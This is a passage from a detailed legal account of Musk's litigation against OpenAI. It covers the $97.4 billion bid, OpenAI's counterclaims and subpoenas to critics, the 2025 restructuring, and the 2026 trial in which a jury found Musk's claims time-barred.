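Dotan reports that Toberoff says he bid to force a determination of the assets' value after the attorneys general ignored his letter. A bid made for that reason can succeed without a sale. In counterclaims filed on April 9, OpenAI (2025) called the bid a sham and alleged that Musk wanted to scare off investors, confuse the valuation and slow down a competitor.

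Some of OpenAI's evidence is weaker than it looks. None of the bidders had examined the business, but bidders usually do that after sending a letter of intent. OpenAI also alleged that the price was a joke about 974 Praf, a character in Iain Banks's novel *Look to Windward*. Even if it was, the bid could still have been serious, since Musk offered and eventually paid $54.20 a share for Twitter, a price widely taken as a joke about marijuana.

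The bid's finances are a better reason for doubt. Musk's group gave no evidence that it had nearly $100 billion. It said it had based the price partly on OpenAI's projections, but OpenAI says it had never published them or shown them to any of the named bidders. Toberoff gave the letter to *The Wall Street Journal* before it reached the board, which makes sense if the main aim was to publicize the price.

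The most damaging evidence came from Ron Baron, whose firm had joined the offer. He told CNBC that he had committed $5 million, about one twenty-thousandth of the price. By OpenAI's account, he also admitted that he had done very little work on the bid and suggested that its purpose was to obtain "discovery" and get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. Discovery is the process by which parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's documents. His description matches the bidders' request for access to records, though he was only one investor and OpenAI was summarizing a television interview in which, it said, he had become flustered.

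Despite this evidence, Musk might well have paid that price, as he had wanted control of OpenAI since 2017. But the board was very unlikely to accept, so the bid let him put a high number in front of the attorneys general with little risk of having to pay it. At the 2026 trial, the judge rebuked Toberoff over testimony about the bid.

### Meta and Mark Zuckerberg

In December 2024, before the bid, Meta wrote to Bonta and asked him to block the conversion. Meta, which competes with both OpenAI and xAI, argued that if OpenAI succeeded, other start-ups could raise tax-deductible donations as charities and turn into businesses once they had something to sell. It added that Musk and Zilis were well placed to represent the public. The tax argument is serious, though Meta also stood to gain if OpenAI had trouble raising money.

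Musk later approached Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the bid. Fortune (2026) published text messages from February 3, 2025, the day before the injunction hearing. Zuckerberg praised Musk's work at DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, and said Meta would take down posts threatening DOGE staff. Musk asked in reply whether Zuckerberg was open to "bidding on the OpenAI IP with me and some others".

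The message supports each side a little. Musk was looking for a partner who could have paid a large part of the price, which suggests the bid wasn't purely a stunt. But he wrote about buying intellectual property and went first to another of OpenAI's competitors, which is not what you would expect from someone trying to rescue a charity.

Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter or took part in the bid, according to an OpenAI statement reported by Metz and Wagner of Bloomberg. OpenAI had learned of the contact from Musk, who named Zuckerberg among the people he had spoken to about financing. It then asked for Meta's own documents. Meta told the court that OpenAI should get any relevant ones from Musk and xAI, and that Meta's internal discussions of the restructuring had nothing to do with the case, according to CTV News. The texts came two months after Meta's letter to Bonta, so they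 are not evidence that Musk was involved in that letter.

### OpenAI's counterclaims

OpenAI brought two claims against Musk and xAI. The first was under California's unfair competition law, which bans unfair and fraudulent business practices and lets a company seek an injunction and the return of money. The second was for interference with OpenAI's prospective business relationships, for which it sought damages, including punitive damages. To win the second claim, OpenAI has to show that Musk disrupted those relationships through conduct that was wrongful apart from the interference itself. OpenAI relied on the alleged unfair competition to show this, so the second claim largely depends on the first.

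OpenAI described the bid as the latest step in a campaign that also included Musk's lawsuits, his letters to regulators and his posts on X, where he had told more than 200 million followers that the company was "evil" and "a total scam". It said that its board had paid for legal and financial advice on the bid and that staff had spent time on it. Those costs are plausible, but the larger alleged harm, that Musk had made it more expensive to raise money, is harder to reconcile with the $40 billion funding round OpenAI announced on March 31, nine days before it filed the counterclaims. The round was the largest a private technology company had ever raised.

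Musk asked the judge to dismiss the counterclaims in May. According to MLex's *Musk moves to dismiss OpenAI counterclaims in US suit over for-profit status* (2025), he argued that the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine and California's litigation privilege covered his letters to attorneys general and to opposing counsel. The doctrine generally protects people who petition the government, even if they hope it will hurt a competitor. The privilege protects what people say as part of a lawsuit.

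On August 12, 2025, Gonzalez Rogers let both counterclaims proceed. She found that the litigation privilege did not cover promoting the bid in the media, because this was too far removed from arguing a case in court, according to Mealey's *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025). At this stage, OpenAI only had to allege that the bid was a sham meant to mislead and that it had caused harm. Belanger (2025), in *Sam Altman finally stood up to Elon Musk after years of X trolling*, quotes the judge calling the "gamesmanship of both sides" "obvious". Gonzalez Rogers postponed the counterclaims until after the first trial because they concerned later events than Musk's main claims did.

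Musk and Altman were arguing on X that same day. Musk had threatened to sue Apple for favoring ChatGPT in its App Store, and Altman replied that he had heard Musk manipulated X to harm competitors. When Musk called him a liar, Altman challenged him to sign an affidavit that he had never ordered changes to X's algorithm for that purpose. The accusation is consistent with the theory behind OpenAI's counterclaims, but Altman offered no proof.

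In April 2026, weeks before the trial, OpenAI asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior" in his efforts against the restructuring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). The counterclaims had not reached trial by July 1, when Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a federal judge in Alabama, to mediate what remained of the case. MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) lists counterclaims among the matters he could mediate.

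### The subpoenas to critics

OpenAI also looked for evidence that Musk was behind its other opponents. In 2025 it subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. They included the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, the Midas Project (a small watchdog group), and Encode, which had tried to file a brief supporting Musk's request for an injunction.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote on X that October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinnertime to serve a subpoena from OpenAI. OpenAI asked about any connection with Musk and requested Encode's communications about SB 53, a California AI safety law that Encode had backed and OpenAI had lobbied to weaken. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked him to name everyone his group had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional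 offices.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that several groups had come out against the restructuring after Musk sued, and that Encode had taken Musk's side in court. He argued that OpenAI was entitled to find out who was funding the groups and whether they were working together. Calvin and Johnston said that Musk did not fund their groups and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate critics. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

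OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about funding. If Musk had secretly paid for a campaign by apparently independent charities, that would have supported the counterclaims, and he had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But a group can disclose its funding without listing the reporters it has talked to, and a state safety bill has little to do with a bid for OpenAI's assets. Small nonprofits also have to pay lawyers to respond to such demands, even when they have nothing to hide.

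### How the restructuring ended

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation, and ordinary shares would replace the capped profits, but the nonprofit would keep choosing the board. OpenAI said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general.

Price remained a problem because the nonprofit was still giving up its claim to profits above the caps. In a May 15 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) said it was complying with the law and denied the accusation by Musk and the coalition of nonprofits that it had breached a charitable trust. In September it said the nonprofit would receive a stake worth more than $100 billion. This did not satisfy Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, which called the nonprofit "little more than a rubber stamp" for the business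 and wanted the state to dissolve it and put its assets to charitable use elsewhere.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28. Jennings issued a statement of no objection to the restructuring, and Bonta agreed not to oppose it, both on conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors, who must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. The Foundation received a stake of about 26 percent in the company, then worth some $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Microsoft received about 27 percent, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47 percent.

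OpenAI denies that Toberoff had anything to do with this. William Savitt, its lead lawyer, told Dotan that the "fake bid did not factor into the company's plans whatsoever". In its counterclaims, however, OpenAI had alleged that the bid complicated any reorganization and the valuation of the nonprofit's assets. Both statements can be true if the bid caused extra work without changing the company's plans, but OpenAI has an interest in portraying the bid as harmful in court while dismissing it in public.

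The numbers mostly support Savitt. The nonprofit's expected share was about a quarter before the bid and 26 percent in the final restructuring. The value of its stake rose from $40 billion to $130 billion mainly because investors' valuation of OpenAI had risen from $157 billion to $500 billion. The extra shares it may receive later could be valuable, but no public evidence connects them to Musk's offer.

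The lawsuit more plausibly had some influence on the question of control. The judge had shown some sympathy for the charitable trust claim in March, and on May 1 she let it continue, four days before OpenAI changed its plan. OpenAI's investors had negotiated rights to withdraw funding or get money back if it failed to simplify its structure, so a long fight over control threatened its funding. But the May ruling came too late to have caused the decision, and other people were pressing for the same result. Fortune reported in April that former employees and others had written to the attorneys general about the threat to the nonprofit's mission, after the coalition of California nonprofits had asked Bonta to secure a fair price.

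Bonta and Jennings are the most likely cause of the change, since they had the power to block the plan and their offices had been negotiating with OpenAI for months. Toberoff probably helped by keeping the issue in the news and raising the risk of going ahead, though he had proposed an auction to the attorneys general and OpenAI conceded control instead.

Altman presented the result as a vindication, telling Musk on X that he had helped turn "the thing you left for dead" into what should be the largest nonprofit ever, and that Musk knew it needed a structure like this one. Toberoff rejected the restructuring the day after it closed, saying the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Neither state had ruled on whether Altman and Brockman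 had broken promises to Musk, and Musk could still ask the court in Oakland to undo the restructuring the states had allowed.

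## The evidence, the 2026 trial and the verdict

By the time the restructuring closed, Musk's lawyers had obtained better evidence through discovery than Musk's own emails: a private journal Greg Brockman kept in OpenAI's early years. In it, Brockman wrote about the period when, according to Musk, Brockman and Altman were making false promises.

The entry that most supported the fraud claim dates from November 2017, two months after Shivon Zilis told Musk that Brockman would like to continue with the nonprofit. Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". By "b-corp" he meant a public benefit corporation. In another entry he called it "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. He also wrote about how he might make a billion dollars. At the trial, Musk's lawyers valued Brockman's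 stake in OpenAI at $30 billion.

OpenAI replied that Musk's side had quoted the notes out of context, and the objection has some merit. The founders had spent that autumn arguing over a for-profit company that Musk wanted to run. When Brockman wrote that he couldn't promise something, he may have been trying not to lie, and his line about moral bankruptcy concerns unfairness to Musk, not to a charity. But the November entry is hard to reconcile with the message Zilis had passed on, unless Brockman changed his mind in between.

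Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who fired Altman in 2023, testified in a pretrial deposition in October 2025. He said he had written a 52-page memo for the board's independent directors, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Much of his material came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. The memo hurt Altman's reputation more than his legal position, because it was about his dealings with colleagues and not about what he had promised Musk six years earlier.

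### The January 2026 ruling

OpenAI and Microsoft asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to decide the case without a trial. At a hearing on January 7, 2026, she said that a jury would have to decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would not become a for-profit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). She issued her ruling on January 15.

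At this stage the judge had to decide only whether a reasonable jury could find for Musk, not what Brockman had meant. She compared his November note with Zilis's September email and left the fraud claim to the jury, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported. She also found "considerable evidence" that Microsoft had known of wrongdoing and not merely suspected it. But she dismissed the claim that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself, because Musk had never had anything like a contract with it. Toberoff, who had called the alleged deceit Shakespearean in his first complaint, responded to the ruling by quoting a line from *Macbeth* about false faces and false hearts.

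OpenAI had also argued that Musk sued too late. The judge had declined to end the case on that ground at the motion to dismiss, and she now declined again because the two sides disagreed about what Musk had learned and when. In March, she told the parties in *Pretrial Order No. 1* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the jury would decide whether he had filed each claim in time.

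### The claim for $134 billion

The day after the January ruling, Musk's lawyers said he was seeking $79 billion to $134 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026). The range came from C. Paul Wazzan, a financial economist. Musk had donated about $38 million, so the top figure was some 3,500 times what he gave.

The number is so large because the remedy is disgorgement, which makes a wrongdoer give up its gains regardless of what the claimant lost. Wazzan therefore started with what OpenAI and Microsoft now had and estimated how much of it came from Musk's early money and help. He put these gains at $65.5 billion to $109.4 billion for OpenAI and $13.3 billion to $25.1 billion for Microsoft, which add up to the range in the filing.

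The prices investors paid can be used to value OpenAI, but estimating how much of that value came from $38 million of early donations is much closer to guesswork, since Microsoft alone later put in $13 billion. Musk's lawyers compared him to an early investor in a start-up, who may make many times what he put in. The comparison was awkward because a donor, unlike an investor, doesn't bargain for a share of the company, and Musk was complaining that others had profited from a charity. Gonzalez Rogers seems to have had doubts too. The news site devtake reports in *A federal jury took two hours to throw out Elon Musk's lawsuit* that she told one of Musk's experts that his analysis seemed "devoid of connection to the underlying facts".

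In April, Musk changed his demands. He asked for any money to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, and for the judge to remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs and make OpenAI a nonprofit research organization again. OpenAI called this a "legal ambush" designed to inject "chaos into the proceedings", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026).

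The complaint about timing was fair, since Musk had been suing for two years and the trial was less than three weeks away. But the new request suited the case much better than the old one, because the injured party in a breach of charitable trust is the charity. The nonprofit owns about 26 percent of the company, so each dollar it received from the company would have left it only about 74 cents better off.

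On April 24, three days before jury selection, the judge let Musk drop his fraud claims. Mekelburg and Burnson (2026), in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, reported that Musk wanted to "streamline" the case. Two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint remained for trial against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Microsoft still faced the claim that it had aided the breach.

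Musk no longer had to prove what Altman and Brockman had privately intended in 2017, but he had also given up the claim for which Brockman's notes were the best evidence. The claims he kept are equitable, meaning they come from a branch of English law in which judges sat without juries. A federal judge hearing such claims may use an advisory jury, whose verdict does not bind her, and the judge did so here. Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026) reported that she had also split the trial into a first phase on liability and a second on remedies, which she would decide alone. In March she had said she would not split it.

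### The trial

The court seated nine jurors and no alternates. Musk and the OpenAI defendants had 24 hours each to present their cases, and Microsoft had eight. Steven Molo led Musk's legal team, with Toberoff as co-counsel. William Savitt and Sarah Eddy of Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz led OpenAI's legal team.

Toberoff's most widely reported moment came on Friday, May 1, when the judge criticized him for bringing out "waste of time" testimony about the $97.4 billion bid. Atkins (2026), in *Don't 'Throw' Young Attys Under Bus, Judge Warns Musk Atty*, reported that she objected that he was slow to acknowledge his own part in the bid. Musk's side was also unwise to raise the bid, because it let the jury see Musk as a would-be buyer.

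Musk testified first. His lawyers relied on messages from 2015 to argue that his gifts came with conditions. Altman had asked him for $30 million over five years, and Musk answered that they had to discuss governance because he didn't want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". Some weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit. Musk was sometimes combative under cross-examination and told Savitt that his questions were "designed to trick me essentially", according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

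Eddy argued that the money came without conditions. The judge told the jurors that a gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease can create a trust, while a gift to the hospital generally does not. This example was narrower than the university example in her January ruling and probably more favorable to OpenAI.

Molo argued that OpenAI had broken the trust, comparing it to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos. He could point to Brockman's stake and to Altman's holdings of more than $1.65 billion in companies that had gone on to sign large deals with OpenAI, including the fusion company Helion Energy and the chipmaker Cerebras. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had fired Altman, testified about their reasons. OpenAI answered that its nonprofit now held a stake worth about $200 billion, and that donations could never have paid for the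 computing power its mission needed.

Savitt, the winning lawyer, told Litigation Daily's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that only Musk had testified to false promises, and that every other witness on the point, including those Musk called, had contradicted him. If his account is right, Musk's case depended heavily on whether jurors believed Musk.

### Stuart Russell and AI safety

Musk also called Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who had supported Encode's attempt to intervene. Gonzalez Rogers would not let Russell tell the jury that AGI might wipe out humanity. She ruled that this would be prejudicial and barred the word "extinction", according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*.

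Each side accused the other of caring too little about safety, and the judge repeatedly cut the subject short. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reported that she did not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it either. She said a federal court might one day hear a case about AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial".

Her position was legally sound. If Musk's donations created a trust, Altman and Brockman had to honor it whether or not AI was dangerous. The danger could partly explain why a donor might insist on a nonprofit, but talk of extinction would have encouraged jurors to decide whom they trusted with the technology. She also saw that Musk was poorly placed to speak for safety, remarking outside the jury's presence that he was building a for-profit AI company "in the exact space".

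### Microsoft's defense

Microsoft deliberately said very little for most of the trial. Its lawyer, Russell Cohen, asked witness after witness whether Microsoft had been involved in the founders' early dealings or whether anyone had told it about them, to show that it had not knowingly helped with any breach. Microsoft had researched OpenAI before investing and found no conditions on Musk's gifts.

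Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Musk had not called to object to any of three milestones in the partnership, although he had Nadella's number. Dechert (2026), Microsoft's law firm, later wrote that this testimony confirmed Musk had never attached conditions to his donations. Nadella could not confirm that, only that nobody had told him of any conditions, which was enough for Microsoft's purposes.

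Cohen ended his closing argument by asking the jury to remember Musk's September 2020 tweet that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

### Why Musk was too late

The jury began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on May 18. Gonzalez Rogers meanwhile started the hearing on remedies, and Wazzan had been testifying for about an hour when a note from the jury arrived at 10:23. According to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026), the verdict form had eight questions and began with the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim. The jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the deadline and did not answer the other questions.

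Each claim's cutoff is the date Musk sued minus the time limit for that claim. A claim was late if he knew or should have known before the cutoff that he could bring it. Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans* (2026) gives the time limits and cutoffs for the three claims. The last column calculates what each cutoff would have been if the filing date of the state suit had counted.

| Claim | Time limit | Date Musk sued | Cutoff | Cutoff using the state suit's date |
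|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | 3 years | August 5, 2024 | August 5, 2021 | End of February 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | 2 years | August 5, 2024 | August 5, 2022 | End of February 2022 |
| Aiding the breach (Microsoft) | 3 years | November 14, 2024 | November 14, 2021 | No change, because the state suit did not name Microsoft |

OpenAI said Musk had known enough long before any of these dates. He had stopped his regular donations in 2017. In 2019, when OpenAI set up its for-profit arm, he received the term sheet, a summary of what investors would get. He knew that Microsoft had invested $1 billion that year. The tweet came eleven months before the earliest cutoff.

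Musk answered that the early deals had not bothered him. He testified that a for-profit arm with capped investor returns was compatible with the mission, as were Microsoft's investments of 2019 and 2021. He said he realized only in late 2022, with Microsoft's $10 billion deal, that Altman and Brockman had broken their word. The deal, which Molo called a "horse of a different color", followed in 2023. On this account, the charitable trust claim met its deadline by more than a year, but the unjust enrichment claim did so by only a few months.

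Musk had some support for this. Subburam (2026) points out in *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense* that Musk testified that Altman texted him after the 2020 tweet to reassure him that OpenAI was keeping to its nonprofit mission. Someone who complains and gets a plausible answer from a trusted colleague can reasonably wait before suing.

But under the discovery rule, which had earlier defeated DC Comics' claims against Toberoff, suspicion is enough to start the limitations period. Musk had publicly described OpenAI as captured by Microsoft, so it was hard for him to claim that he had no reason to suspect anything for another two years. The argument also weakened his case on the merits. For his claims to be timely, he had to accept a for-profit arm, billions of dollars from Microsoft and an exclusive license, and maintain that the breach came only afterward. OpenAI added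 that it had spent his donations long before 2023.

The jury had to decide what Musk had known, and Brockman's notes were evidence only of Brockman's own thinking, so they could not help Musk's case on this point.

OpenAI's lawyers told the jury both that nothing wrong had happened and that Musk should have noticed the alleged wrongdoing years earlier. These positions are compatible, because a person can know all the facts on which he later bases a bad claim.

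### Would the state suit have saved him?

Musk filed the state suit on February 29, 2024, 158 days before Toberoff filed the federal case. If the federal claims could have kept the earlier filing date, each cutoff for the OpenAI defendants would have moved back by the same 158 days. That would have helped Musk only if the fact that put him on notice came to light between the end of February and August 5, 2021, or between the same dates in 2022 for unjust enrichment.

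The term sheet and the tweet are both too early for that. Among the events the two sides argued over, only Microsoft's 2021 investment could fall in the gap, and Musk said it hadn't troubled him. So Toberoff's decision to withdraw the state suit and start again very probably made no difference to the result. Keeping the earlier date would not have been simple either. A withdrawn suit generally does not pause the limitations period, so Musk would have had to keep the state suit going. He would also have had to persuade a judge that the later claims grew out of it, because Irell & Manella had built it around a contract.

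Microsoft's cutoff was more than three months later than OpenAI's because Toberoff did not name Microsoft as a defendant until November. The later date made no difference because the tweet came before both cutoffs.

### What the judge did with the verdict

Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once. She said she had been ready to dismiss the claims on the spot because there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding". She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft. Reports differ on whether the jury separately found that claim was filed too late or did not need to decide it.

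Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". Savitt told reporters that the decision was substantive because it meant Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Both men overstated their case. The jurors had listened to three weeks of evidence and rejected Musk's account of what he knew and when, which is more than a technicality. But the verdict form had no question about why he had waited. The jurors made no finding on whether his gifts created a trust or whether anyone broke it. They also did not reach OpenAI's defense of "unclean hands", the rule that a court may refuse an equitable remedy to someone who has behaved badly in the matter.

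### The appeal and the remaining claims

Outside the courthouse, Toberoff summed up the next step for reporters in one word, "appeal", according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

He needed permission to appeal right away, because a party can normally appeal only when the trial court has finished with the whole case. Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still open. By May 22 he had asked Gonzalez Rogers for that permission, and OpenAI had opposed the request. She had promised a short written ruling on the dismissal.

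The judge suggested that Musk would have a hard time on appeal, because when the deadline expired is a question of fact (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. The advisory jury complicates the appeal a little. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit would review the judge's own finding, and Musk would have to show that it was clearly wrong or that she had made a mistake about the law.

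Proctor, the mediator the judge appointed on July 1, can mediate the antitrust claims, the counterclaims and "all claims that have not reached Final Judgment", according to MLex. That wording would cover the claims Musk lost in May if she had not yet entered final judgment on them.

Later that month Musk won an order that could lead the court to consider his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI had asked the judge to dismiss them. Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, doubted that the claims would get far, given the judge's skepticism. The claims may also be harder to win because Microsoft, in its defense at the trial, explained to her in detail how the partnership had paid for OpenAI's work.

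Musk's companies are also suing OpenAI in Texas, accusing it of conspiring with Apple to monopolize the market for AI chatbots. Apple settled in September 2026 on undisclosed terms. A jury in Fort Worth will hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026). John Hughes of Bartlit Beck will lead for Musk's companies, with lawyers from two other firms, neither of them Toberoff's. The 凤凰网 report, from late November, still gives the May verdict as the outcome in Oakland.
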